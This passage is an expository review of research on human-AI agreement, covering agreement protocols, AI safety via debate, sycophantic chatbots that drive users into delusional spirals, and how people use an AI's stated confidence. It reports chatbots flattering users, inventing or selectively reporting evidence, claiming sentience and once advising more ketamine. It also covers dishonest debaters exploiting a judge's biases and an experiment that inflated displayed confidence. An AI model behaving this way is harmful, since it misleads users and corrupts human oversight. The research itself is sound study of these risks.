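No one can make a doctor run a calibration algorithm. Collina and colleagues reasonably argue that a weaker assumption is more likely to be true of her, but experiments on how people use confidence are needed to show how close she comes to meeting it. Meeting the condition also takes no skill. A doctor who immediately agrees with a calibrated AI and repeats whatever it tells her is also conversation calibrated, even though she adds nothing.

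### Starting from different priors

A doctor and an AI have learned from different cases, so they are unlikely to share a prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how hard it is to reach agreement without a shared prior. The revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), contains the latest bounds.

His protocol has two stages. The parties first exchange estimates until some single prior is compatible with what both of them now believe. Each informative message lets at least one of them tell apart states that they could not tell apart before, and with D possible states this can happen only about D times for each. Both then adopt the common prior and follow Aaronson's protocol. For one person, one AI and one task, the number of messages is at most proportional to

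D + 1/(ε²δ²)

With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first can be far larger, because a patient described by 30 yes-or-no findings has over a billion possible states.

Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, protocols need communication proportional to D if they build a common prior in this way and no single bit can shift beliefs by more than a fixed factor. His lower bound for all possible protocols does not depend on D. For two parties and one task, it is only about log(1/ε) bits, so a different kind of protocol might need much less communication.

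These figures assume ideal reasoners. Nayebi also considers parties with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples and send noisy messages. The time his procedure may need grows exponentially with D. Even if two such parties already share a prior, aim only to be within 0.5 of each other half the time, and imitate perfect Bayesians only loosely, his bound has about 19 trillion digits.

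That number is an upper limit for one procedure, and the parties might finish much sooner. But Nayebi also proves that every procedure of this sampling type can require exponentially many samples. If two priors differ only about a state with a probability near e^(−D), a party must draw around e^D samples to notice. A difference that small hardly affects ordinary decisions, so the result matters mostly for rare disasters. He concludes that people who oversee AI should concentrate on the most dangerous situations instead of covering every case evenly.

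### Why both results can be true

Nayebi lists the protocols of Collina and colleagues among those that work for limited reasoners without a common prior, so he sees no contradiction. The table compares what the theorems assume and guarantee when ε and δ are both 0.1.

| Result | Assumption about the person | Learns outcomes? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Perfect Bayesian, shared correct prior | Not needed | 1,000 messages |
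| Collina and colleagues, probabilities | Right on average | After every case | 1,000 rounds in 90% of cases |
| Collina and colleagues, recommendations | Right on average, names the best action | After every case | 100 rounds in 90% of cases |
| Nayebi, ideal reasoners | Perfect Bayesian, any prior | Not needed | Proportional to D + 10,000 |
| Nayebi, limited reasoners | Imitates a Bayesian by sampling | Not needed | Time up to exponential in D |

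Much of the difference comes from whether the parties observe outcomes. The doctor and the AI learn what happened to each patient, so they can correct their averages without describing every possible state of the world, and D does not appear in the calculation. Nayebi's parties have a single conversation and learn nothing from the world during it, so they have to reconcile their beliefs about every possible state.

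The less demanding guarantee is also weaker. It allows the parties to disagree in a tenth of cases, and a rare disaster could fall entirely within that tenth. It also assumes that the doctor is already right on average, which she generally won't be if she starts from a wrong prior. In that case, the theorem does not cover her until experience has corrected her. Nayebi's first stage reconciles the parties' priors, a step that Collina and colleagues leave to experience.

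### What debate asks of the judge

A person cannot learn from an outcome that never comes or comes too late. For example, she may have to decide whether to run an AI-written program before she can find out whether it contains a serious flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such questions in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner.

The judge does not have to agree with either AI about the whole question. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of one AI that writes code and another that looks for flaws in it. As the two narrow their dispute, the judge has to understand only a specific claim about one piece of the code. But she has to rule on that claim correctly, because, as Nayebi notes, the guarantees for debate depend on exact verification by a correct and unbiased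 judge.

The judge's mistakes do little harm if they are random. Suppose she is right about 70% of these final claims. Honest debaters then win 70% of the time, so training rewards honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) likewise argues that random errors should average out over training. But if a certain emotional appeal makes her wrong 60% of the time, debaters who use it win more often than they lose, and further training teaches them to use it more.

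The safety case therefore requires a limit on the judge's systematic error and, where a model simulates her judgements, a second limit on the errors the simulation can add. How low these limits must be is an open problem. The proposal concerns AI research and development, where moral and emotional bias is probably less common but cognitive biases and failures of reasoning are still expected. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a related suggestion by Irving and Askell (2019) that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum ability.

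When two AIs debate, even a perfect judge can reach the wrong verdict if neither AI can show her the flaw in an argument. A dishonest AI might support a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is false. If neither AI knows which one, the honest AI can only guess, and 99 times in 100 it will ask the judge to check a true step. She correctly finds that the step is true, so the dishonest AI wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

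Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by changing the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability instead of having to find the false one. In the example, it could give every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only about a 37% chance of holding. The prover has to claim that a particular estimate is too high or too low, which is hard when it cannot tell the false step from the others.

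Some sound arguments also fail as a result. If each step has a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%, the whole argument holds with a probability of about 90%, so the verdict depends on a difference that the estimator may not be able to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. They need stability only to make the protocol useful. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, and in the safety case an unstable question gets no answer.

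This remedy does not correct the judge's biases, because she still decides the final narrow claim. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested human judgement by adding rhetoric aimed at known biases to one side of debates with known correct answers. The researchers showed candidate debates to a language model and kept only those in which the rhetoric moved its verdict towards the intended side. This selection means the experiment cannot measure how often an ordinary debate would mislead a person. The selected debates are closer to what training could produce, since an AI rewarded for winning would also keep rhetoric that had moved its judge.

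## Would perfect reasoning protect a user from a flattering AI?

In a debate, a second AI has an incentive to expose the first one's errors. A person who talks to a single chatbot has no such check, and the chatbot may simply agree with her, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on users' ratings, and users often rate agreement highly. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

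*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who apply Bayes' rule without error and found that flattery could still make them nearly certain of something false. How often this happens depends mostly on what the user believes about the chatbot.

### A hundred rounds of agreement

In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out giving that a probability of 50%. In each round she says "safe" or "dangerous", with the probabilities she currently gives to each. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one of them. Each piece points to the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the falsehood.

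In an impartial reply, the chatbot truthfully reports one piece of evidence chosen at random. In a flattering reply, it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. The flattery rate is the probability that a given reply is flattering. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for the leading models. For each of 11 flattery rates, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

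The unaware user thinks every reply is impartial, so each report of danger multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She passes 99% confidence once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12. Even an impartial chatbot misleads about 0.7% of users this way in 100 rounds, through bad luck. When every reply was flattering, half of the users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. The reports then had no connection to the truth, so the outcome depended on which opinions the user happened to state early.

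To separate flattery from plain misinformation, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invents reports at random. It misled unaware users less often than the flatterer at every rate above zero. If all its reports are random, a standard random-walk formula predicts that it misleads 23% of users within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the flatterer. The difference comes from feedback, because a user who has just received support for an opinion is more likely to state it again.

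Restricting the chatbot to true statements helps, but a flatterer can still choose which truth to report. If the user says "dangerous", at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her 64% of the time. The table gives the chance, calculated from the model's settings, that an unaware user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood in a conversation with no time limit. The chances are somewhat lower over 100 rounds.

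| Flattery rate | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

Once a user is convinced of the falsehood, she states it nearly every time. If a chatbot that invents evidence has a flattery rate above 17%, more than half of its replies then support the falsehood, and she stays convinced. For a chatbot restricted to the truth, the threshold is 42%. Below these thresholds, the impartial replies eventually change her mind.

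### Correct updating on a wrong assumption

The unaware user updates perfectly but has the wrong model of her adviser, so she meets only part of the standard of rationality that most theorems about advice require. She gives every flattering reply full weight as evidence, and someone who updated more slowly would be safer. A person who moved her odds by 10% per report instead of 50% would need 49 more reports of danger than of safety to reach 99% confidence in the danger. Chandra and colleagues present their ideal users as an upper limit on how well real people could resist flattery, but this does not follow for the unaware user.

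The paper's informed user is a fairer test of the title's claim. She knows how the chatbot works but not how often it flatters. She starts by treating every flattery rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and updates her beliefs about the vaccines and the chatbot together.

For example, suppose she knows that half of the chatbot's replies are flattering and that it may invent evidence. When she says "dangerous", it agrees with probability 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.7 if they are safe. Agreement therefore raises her odds that vaccines are dangerous by only a seventh. Disagreement cuts those odds by a third, because a flattering reply never disagrees.

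In the simulations, the informed user believed the falsehood far less often than the unaware one at every flattery rate. At rates between 10% and 50%, she was still significantly more likely to believe it than with an impartial chatbot. At 60% and above, her risk declined because she could quickly tell that the chatbot was flattering her.

The chatbot restricted to true statements misled informed users more often than the one that invented evidence, and it raised their risk significantly at every rate of flattery from 20% upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, and their settings support this. When both chatbots always flatter, the one that can invent evidence agrees with the user every time, while the truthful one has to contradict her after 36% of her "dangerous" statements and 16% of her "safe" ones, so it looks more independent than it is.

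"Significantly" here refers to statistics and not to size. With 10,000 runs per setting, a rise from 0.3% to 0.5% would count.

### A limit of one in 99

How large the informed user's risk can get has a mathematical answer. Take her odds of danger, meaning the probability she gives to "dangerous" divided by the probability she gives to "safe". They start at 1 and reach 99 when she is 99% sure of the falsehood. Each message m multiplies them by P(m | dangerous) / P(m | safe). Vaccines are in fact safe, so if her model is right, message m arrives with probability P(m | safe). The average multiplier is then

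Σ P(m | safe) × P(m | dangerous) / P(m | safe) = Σ P(m | dangerous) = 1

In the example with a known flattery rate of 50%, this is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same short proof for the odds in a statistical test.

Her odds therefore average 1 no matter when the conversation ends. Suppose it ends as soon as her odds reach 99, which happens with probability q. Those cases contribute at least 99q to the average, and odds cannot be negative, so 99q is at most 1. So the chance that she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, however long the conversation lasts.

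Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes how it lets experimenters check their results after every observation without raising the rate of false alarms. The actual risk is usually a little below the limit. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that the inequality is exact only if the odds never jump past the threshold. When a user knows her chatbot is impartial, her odds jump from about 86 to about 130, so she crosses the threshold in at most one in 130 conversations.

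The proof fails for the unaware user. If half of the replies are flattering, her odds of danger grow by an average factor of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1.25 each time she says "dangerous". If every reply is flattering, her risk is 50%, about fifty times the limit.

The informed user is unsure of the flattery rate, so the limit applies to her risk averaged over her prior, which covers all rates from 0% to 100%. That average cannot exceed 1.01%. If her risk is higher than this at some moderate rates, it must be lower at others. So the title is right that flattery can raise an ideal Bayesian's risk, but she is still wrong about as rarely as anyone who is 99% sure should expect to be. Against this kind of reassurance, Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases matter when a chatbot has a billion users, since 0.1% of them is a million people.

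They also compare the informed user to the judge who knows a prosecutor's strategy and is still persuaded by it. The same kind of limit applies to the judge, but it gives her little protection because she convicts at even odds. Someone who must be 99% sure before acting is much harder to exploit. Initial beliefs matter too, and most people start out thinking it very unlikely that they live in a false universe. For a user who initially gives a falsehood a 1% chance and must be 99% sure before acting, the limit is one in 9,801.

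However, an average can hide bad cases. If the user gives probability w to the kind of chatbot she actually has, her risk with that chatbot can be as high as 1/(99w). At w = 10% this limit is about 10%, and at w = 1% it exceeds 100%, so it offers no protection. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports simulations of a related problem, in which a Bayesian who stops collecting data once the odds reach 10 to 1 can be overconfident if the data do not come from the prior she assumed.

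A warning that chatbots flatter would therefore help an ideal user only if she took seriously the possibility that her chatbot flatters as much as it does. Real users may not respond even then. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people who noticed the flattery accepted or even liked it.

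### Evidence drawn from her own guess

The flattering AI in that model searches for the most supportive thing it can report. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that milder behavior is enough to mislead. Their chatbot produces the sort of evidence one would expect if the user's stated guess were true, and the user mistakes it for evidence about the world.

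Suppose she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, with the same 0.6 and 0.4 as before. She says "dangerous" 70% of the time, so she receives a report of danger with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. That report raises her belief to 77.8%, while a report of safety lowers it to 60.9%. The average is 0.54 × 77.8% + 0.46 × 60.9% = 70%, which is where she began. Her belief doesn't change on average because the messages arrive with the probabilities that her own beliefs predict. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of hypotheses.

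As the reports accumulate, though, her own belief drifts from 70% towards certainty. In the long run, 70% of such users become sure of the falsehood and 30% sure of the truth. With impartial evidence, nearly all of them would find the truth. The reports alone would not make her suspicious, because they look just like evidence from a world that matches her beliefs. She could detect the problem only by checking whether the reports follow her guesses.

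### Guessing a rule with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a variant of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, then received a new sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. They saw three sequences over three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower rules such as "increases by 2".

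A chatbot told to confirm that guess might offer 8-10-12, and one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the true rule. Another version drew on a fixed list of random even numbers, and a default version had no instructions for choosing sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
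| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The results on confidence are stronger than those on finding the rule. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose 10.5 points for those who received confirming sequences and fell 15.8 points for those who received contradicting ones. The rule was found by 8.4% of the confirming group and 14.1% of the contradicting group, rates that did not differ significantly. People who received random sequences found the rule about five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. That difference is clear, but it comes from an exploratory comparison, and more people in the random group left before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group). Random sequences also did more to lower people's confidence than to lead them to the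 rule, which seven in ten still missed.

The default chatbot had about the same effect as the one told to confirm. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the default chatbot was drawing on people's guesses. The sequence 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6, and a chatbot might offer it whatever the user had said. Batista and Griffiths list a preference for coherent continuations among the possible causes, along with training on users' ratings. Praise does not seem to have been the main problem, because users did better with a fifth version of the chatbot, which was told to validate their thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. With that version, 11.8% of users found the rule, about twice the share with the default.

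### What the models leave out

Both models treat a chatbot's message as evidence about an outside fact, but real conversations that end in delusion contain much more than such evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

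Flattery appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these logs, and 37.5% of their messages attributed grand significance to the user or her ideas. The chatbots also implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21% of their messages, and every user came to treat the chatbot as sentient. The chatbot is both the source and the subject of such claims, and a user has no known likelihoods, such as 0.6 and 0.4, for weighing them.

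All 19 users also expressed affection for the chatbot or romantic interest in it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Chandra and colleagues fix the length at 100 rounds, so their model cannot represent a user who stays because she feels attached. Extra rounds would not weaken the limit of one in 99 for a user with the right model of the chatbot, but they would give an unaware user more chances to cross the threshold.

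Moore and colleagues selected chat logs that showed signs of delusion, so their figures do not measure how often flattery leads to delusion. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Later models add some of the missing psychology. In Gallacher's model, summarised in *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the chatbot flatters more as the user becomes more satisfied, and false beliefs grow faster. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) drops Bayes' rule and multiplies the strength of the chatbot's echo by the user's liking for flattery. If the product is below a critical value, her belief returns to its starting point. Above that value, her belief settles on one side or the other, and at one and a half times the value she ends up about 83% sure. Strong outside evidence can still pull her back. A user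 who doesn't care for flattery is immune to it however much she receives. This is consistent with the accounts of people who recognised the flattery and enjoyed it, but the researchers have not fitted the model to data.

Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a test. A user can open several separate conversations about a question she is undecided about, lean slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and see whether the chatbot gives evidence for whichever side she leans toward.

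None of these models gives the chatbot a tendency to stick to what it has already said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each delusional message in a similar set of logs raised the odds of later ones. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influenced users less strongly but for longer. The largest accumulated influence was from chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones. On average it added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusional message, roughly tripling the odds, compared with 0.38 for chatbots' influence on users. These are patterns over time in the logs of 19 harmed people and do not prove causation.

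If the pattern is causal, the simulations leave out one way that users get trapped in delusions. The flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' model responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it supports a doubt as soon as the user voices one. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages would keep defending the delusion after the user had begun to question it.

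## Can people make good use of an AI's stated confidence?

A flattering chatbot hides how unreliable it is. Other AI systems report their reliability as a number, which is usually judged by its calibration. Calibration is enough for a rational person who also knows how the AI's errors relate to her own, but most people need more.

### Calibrated numbers in the wrong order

Suppose a doctor is never less willing to treat a patient when she or the AI becomes more confident that the patient is infected. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call such a person rational. They prove that in infinitely many decision problems, every rational decision rule does worse than the best rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence rises with the true risk.

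The table adds numbers to a small example from their proof. Each of the six filled cells represents a sixth of the patients and shows what share of that group is infected.

| Doctor's confidence | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | no patients |
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Both the doctor and the AI are calibrated. Among the patients to whom the AI gives 40%, the infection rates are 20%, 20% and 80%, which average 40%. If the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the best rule is to treat only the three groups with an 80% infection rate, which is right 80% of the time. But under this rule, a doctor who is 60% sure would have to treat when the AI gives 40% or 80%, but wait when it gives 50%.

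A doctor who trusts the AI more when its confidence is higher will not do that. At best, she can treat every patient about whom she is 60% sure, plus those for whom she and the AI both say 50%. She is then right 70% of the time, which is still better than the 60% she or the AI would get alone.

A pattern like this could arise if the AI gives smokers a 50% chance of infection and non-smokers 40%, because smokers have more infections, while the doctor judges by how bad the cough is. When the cough is bad, smoking rather than infection may be the cause, so the AI's higher number goes with a lower risk. Each of the AI's numbers is right on average but wrong for patients with a given kind of cough.

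This theorem uses "rational" in an unusual sense. A rational receiver in the Bayesian sense would know the table and get 80%. The theorem measures how much worse someone who does not know the table can do by following a sensible habit, and few doctors would guess that 40% should worry them more than 50%. A better model may not remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that it can occur even when the AI reports the exact probability given everything it observes, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things the AI does not observe.

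### A threshold for each level of confidence

Their remedy is to align the AI's confidence with the doctor's, so that the true risk never falls when one of the two confidences rises and the other rises or stays the same. In the table, alignment fails in the bottom row, where the risk drops from 80% to 20% as the AI's confidence rises. It also fails in the middle column.

With alignment, the doctor's best rule is to treat when the AI's confidence is above some threshold, which can be lower when she is more confident herself. This works because treatment is worthwhile when the risk exceeds some level, here 50%, and for a fixed level of her own confidence, the risk never falls as the AI's confidence rises. She therefore never has to treat when the AI's confidence is 40% but wait when it is 50%, if her own confidence is the same.

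Small violations of alignment cause limited losses. If the risk never falls by more than α where it should rise, except in a small share of cases, at least one simple rule loses at most 2.5α, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When α is two percentage points, the loss is at most 0.05.

A developer can produce aligned numbers by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, much as a conversation-calibrated AI does with her estimates. In the example, the AI would take her confidence into account before showing 20% or 80%, and she would be right 80% of the time if she treated whenever the number was above 50%. With three levels of confidence, a tolerance of 0.1 and ten bins for the AI's numbers, one of the methods that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyse needs about 64,000 past cases for a 95% guarantee, ignoring constants. Alignment alone requires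 less than this calibration, because it concerns only the order of the numbers.

The two researchers looked for the effect in 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who had judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and strangers' incomes before and after seeing an AI's confidence. People raised their own confidence more when the AI's was higher, which supports the assumption that they trust higher numbers more. The city photographs were the only task where the confidences were nearly aligned, and the only one where people with AI advice separated the two kinds of case better than the AI did alone. But the four tasks also differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't establish that alignment was the reason. The researchers later varied alignment deliberately in a card game with 703 players, and *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports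 that better alignment went with better decisions.

### How many patients does it take to learn?

A doctor could in principle learn the whole table from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculate how long that takes. They measure regret, the total utility she loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If she distinguishes H levels of her own confidence and the AI shows B levels, then for any way of learning there is a problem in which her regret is at least proportional to

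√(H × B × T)

With alignment, a simple method keeps regret within a multiple of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on B. If H is small compared with log T, the bound improves to √(T × log T).

The improvement comes from having less to learn. Suppose the doctor has four levels of confidence and the AI states its confidence in whole percentages, which gives about 100 levels. Without alignment, she may have to learn what to do in each of the 400 combinations separately. With alignment, she needs to learn only four thresholds for the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own, and each patient's outcome shows how well every possible threshold would have worked at her level of confidence for that patient.

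If we ignore constants, reducing the average loss to 0.05 per patient takes 160,000 patients without alignment, or 32 years for a doctor with 5,000 appointments a year. With alignment, it takes about 15,000 patients (three years) under the general bound and about 3,200 (eight months) under the sharper one. A cruder remedy is to round the AI's confidence to ten levels, which would reduce the number of patients needed without alignment from 160,000 to 16,000 but discard some information.

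These figures assume that she learns the right answer for every patient, whatever she decided. That is realistic when she sends off a culture and starts the antibiotic before the result arrives. But a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea by running learning programs on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Programs that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that learned every combination separately, except on the income-guessing task. They succeeded despite imperfect alignment because they need only a weaker condition, that at each level of a person's confidence, the true probability rises with the AI's confidence. The income task did not meet even this condition. Since the learners were programs, the tests show that the data contained a rule simple enough to learn quickly, but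 not whether the participants would have learned it.

### Good advice and no better diagnoses

Experts do not necessarily make good use of an AI's stated probabilities. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists assessed the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI's probabilities changed a radiologist's assessment of the same case. The researchers judged correctness against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

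The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Blackwell's argument implies that a rational receiver with correct beliefs could not get worse in this way.

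To identify what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues express a radiologist's belief that a finding is present as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

log-odds after = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

A Bayesian has b = d = 1 and measures the AI's evidence in light of what she has already seen. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect". In the same model, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers call this "signal dependence neglect".

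Automation neglect alone would not have made anyone worse off, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only when a Bayesian would change it too. The second error can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist looking at one X-ray puts the probability at 50%. The AI's estimate is 30%. Taken by itself, that is well above the base rate and multiplies the odds by almost 3.9. She gives this evidence a quarter of its weight and raises her estimate to 59%. But if the AI usually gives more than 30% to images that look this suspicious to her, its estimate is evidence against a finding, and she should have lowered her own.

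The radiologists' estimates tended to rise when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, while the Bayesian benchmark fell. The researchers sorted the assessments by how a person who neglects dependence would respond to the AI.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than a Bayesian | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but further than a Bayesian | 52% | +0.032 |
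| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost cancel.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. If missing a disease is harmful enough, their preferred policy involves radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's numbers. This drastic solution fits a particular situation, in which the AI dated from 2019 and the participants had seen only fifty practice cases.

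Radiologists in ordinary practice have more time to adapt. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 of them through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking, and agreement rates don't show which.

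### Knowing how good one is

To decide when to defer to an AI, a person also needs to know how reliable she is herself. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the 227 radiologists' assessments to see who gained most from AI. He measured each radiologist's calibration by the gap between average confidence and accuracy without AI. Someone who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points.

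He scored yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, whereas the original analysis concentrated on two. On this measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more, which is as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, because they had more errors to correct. An earlier experiment with online participants had found the same two patterns.

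These are correlations, and the one for calibration is no longer statistically significant if calibration is measured within ten bands of confidence instead of on average, or if the analysis omits the 35 radiologists who assessed each case first without AI and then with it. Still, the result fits the theory, because a doctor who is too sure of herself will discount a more reliable AI, however well calibrated its stated confidence is.

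### Turning the confidence up

If people give an AI's confidence too little weight, a developer could exaggerate it to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), using the tasks with paintings, photographs, comments and incomes. Participants answered a question on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated.

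People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how much the person's answer would change. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. The best change was to overstate the confidence, by a large amount even for the least certain advice.

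In new experiments, people who saw the exaggerated numbers generally did better than people who saw the original ones. Among British participants, who had played no part in fitting the networks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for city photographs.

The radiologists' weights show how much the AI might have to exaggerate to compensate fully. To move someone with b = 0.26 from even odds to 90%, the AI would have to display a confidence of 99.98%, assuming her weight stayed the same.

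Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead its users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. Apart from the concern about honesty, the method works only on people who don't know about it. Someone who learns that "95%" means "right 80% of the time" can translate the number back, and a developer who responds with more exaggeration leaves less room to signal real certainty. Exaggeration also makes bad advice more persuasive. In these experiments, the advice was right more often than the average participant on every task, and the gains were larger where the advice was more accurate. A specialist who is more accurate than her software could make worse decisions if it exaggerated its confidence.

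Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite this result as one of the puzzles that motivated their theory, but misalignment cannot explain it. The exaggerated display kept all the confidence values in the same order, so it was exactly as well aligned as the original, and users could follow any strategy of relying more on higher values with either display. A simpler explanation for the gain is that users give the AI's confidence too little weight. Neither method can replace the other, because calibrating the AI for each level of the user's confidence corrects the order of the values, while exaggeration corrects how strongly the user responds to them.

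### Confidence in words

Chatbots seldom give users a probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people do not usually ask for one, and proposes relying on phrases such as "probably" or "I am not entirely sure" instead. The researchers collected human ratings of many such phrases so that developers can check whether a model's wording matches its accuracy.

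*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes overconfidence as a well-established finding about language models, which often make flat statements when the evidence calls for hedging or not answering. Training on users' ratings may contribute to this, as it does to flattery, because users prefer answers that sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people accept too many wrong answers from overconfident models, and argues that developers should measure how users act on a model's stated confidence as well as how accurate it is.

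That is compatible with the radiology result, where people gave the AI too little weight, because the radiologists had their own reading of the X-ray to fall back on, while a person who asks a chatbot about something she knows nothing about has no estimate of her own. A single correction for everyone, such as more assertive wording, would help the first group and harm the second.

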